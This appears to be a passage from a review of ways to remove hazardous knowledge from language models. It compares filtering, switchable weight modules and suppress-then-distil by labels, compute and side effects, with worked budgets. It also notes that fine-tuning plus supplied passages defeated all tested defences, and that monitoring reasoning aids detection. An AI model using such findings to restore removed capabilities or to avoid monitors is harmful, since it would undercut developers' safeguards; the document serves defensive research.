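Roland and colleagues score removal by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the removed subject as well as the model being tested, so lower is better. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. With complete labels, the two methods scored about the same at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These scores are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's slowdown of 7,000, which looks far stronger. Rathi and Radford stripped unrelated tokens from their medical test text, while Roland and colleagues averaged over whole documents, in which any competent model can predict most of the words.

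Because the developer can switch each module on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A virology laboratory could use a version with virology knowledge while the public gets one without it. Filtering needs a separate pretraining run for each version, so it took five times as much compute for the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared. A simpler alternative is to pretrain on filtered data, then train a LoRA adapter for each subject. This worked about as well with complete labels, but it scored 0.85 when half the labels were missing, and performance fell when several adapters were on at once.

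Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation persists after post-training.

### Labels, compute and side effects

| | Filter, then pretrain | Removable weights | Suppress, then distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | The whole corpus, usually from a classifier | The same, but many can be missing | Under 0.01% of the data in small experiments |
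| **Extra compute** | About 1% for the filter | About 5%, or slightly more weights to run | A distillation run |
| **Removing something new later** | Pretrain again | Pretrain again, unless it has its own module | Suppress and distil again |
| **Restoring something later** | Train on the removed text | Switch the module on | Use the original teacher |
| **Neighbouring subjects** | Some loss, more with a strict filter | Small loss | The student inherits any damage from unlearning |
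| **Largest model tested** | 6.9 billion | 5 billion | 0.3 billion with fresh weights |

The difference in labels is smaller than it looks because, as Fabien Roger noted, a classifier can do most of the labelling. Being able to remove a newly discovered capability matters more, since developers often discover dangerous capabilities only after training. Rathi and Radford found that if filtering removed too much, a developer could train the missing knowledge back in fairly efficiently, though this would still be expensive for an attacker.

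O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. The biology results may therefore not carry over to deception.

### Two budgets

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 24 billion parameters and regularly distils it into a student with 8 billion, using 1 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about 2. The student's training and the teacher's predictions together take

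$$(6 \times 8 + 2 \times 24) \times 10^{9} \times 10^{12} = 96 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Suppressing a capability in the teacher might take 100 million tokens. Even a hundred attempts would add only about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

A second developer does not otherwise distil and wants only one 8-billion-parameter model. Assume that ordinary pretraining takes 15 trillion tokens for either developer and that filtering adds 0.83 per cent. Assume also that, if the second developer did distil, it would train a student of the same size for as long as pretraining took.

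| Situation | Route | Operations (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Already distils | Planned run, nothing removed | 96 |
| | Suppress first, student already has fresh weights | 97 |
| | Suppress first, fresh student needs 5 trillion tokens | 481 |
| | Pretrain the student on filtered data | 726 |
| Does not distil, no model yet | Filter, then pretrain | 726 |
| | Pretrain, suppress, then distil | 1,680 |
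| Does not distil, has an unfiltered model | Filter, then pretrain again | 726 |
| | Suppress, then distil | 960 |

For the first developer, suppression takes almost no extra compute if the student already starts from fresh weights. Many small models instead start as pruned copies of their teachers, and a fresh student would need more data. The table's figure of 5 trillion tokens is a guess. Distillation takes less compute than filtering as long as the student trains on fewer than about 7.5 trillion tokens. This threshold accounts for the teacher also processing each token, which doubles the compute per token.

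Filtering before pretraining seems the better choice for the second developer, unless the data that teaches the unwanted capability is hard to identify. If an unfiltered model already exists, distillation uses less compute only if it needs less than about three-quarters of the pretraining tokens. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a student trained from scratch needed as many tokens as pretraining, and UNDO's savings would make the compute for the two routes roughly equal. There is also evidence that filtering works in much larger models.

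The first developer should reconsider filtering before pretraining a new teacher. Filtering that teacher's data would protect every student distilled from it, so the developer would not have to suppress the same capability again.

### Looking the knowledge up or working it out

With either method, the model may still get the removed knowledge from its prompt or a search tool, and a capable model might work it out from more basic science.

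O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that filtered models can use hazardous information they are given to read. They wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Wei expects the problem to grow as models do more of their own research.

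In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues replied that the model adds little if a person can give it the right document, because that person could read the document themselves. O'Brien now describes this as an argument about the models of that time, which gave no obvious help to attackers who already had the material. The argument is weaker for a model that can find, compare and apply dozens of papers that a novice would not understand.

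Working the knowledge out is harder than reading it. Members of Lee's team accept that a capable enough model might manage it, but argue that removal still helps:

- **Time.** Without the relevant facts and rules of thumb, reasoning about a subject is slower and more prone to error.
- **Specifics.** Some facts do not follow from general principles. No amount of reasoning reveals which security measures a particular data centre uses.
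- **Detection.** A model that has to search or reason at length leaves more evidence than one that answers from memory.

Rathi and Radford likewise argue that a model that lacks the knowledge would have to write out a good deal of reasoning about the forbidden subject, which gives a classifier much more text to classify than a short question and answer.

The argument about specifics seems the strongest, particularly for laboratory work, where many details come from failed experiments rather than theory. The value of delay depends on how long it lasts, and a model that works unattended overnight takes little of its user's time. There seems to be no published test of how long a frontier model takes to work out a subject that has been removed from it, so the length of the delay is unknown.

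Detection helps only while a company runs the model itself and can monitor the reasoning, the searches and the documents that users supply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could even make use of the weakness by releasing a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, which the model can read when needed.
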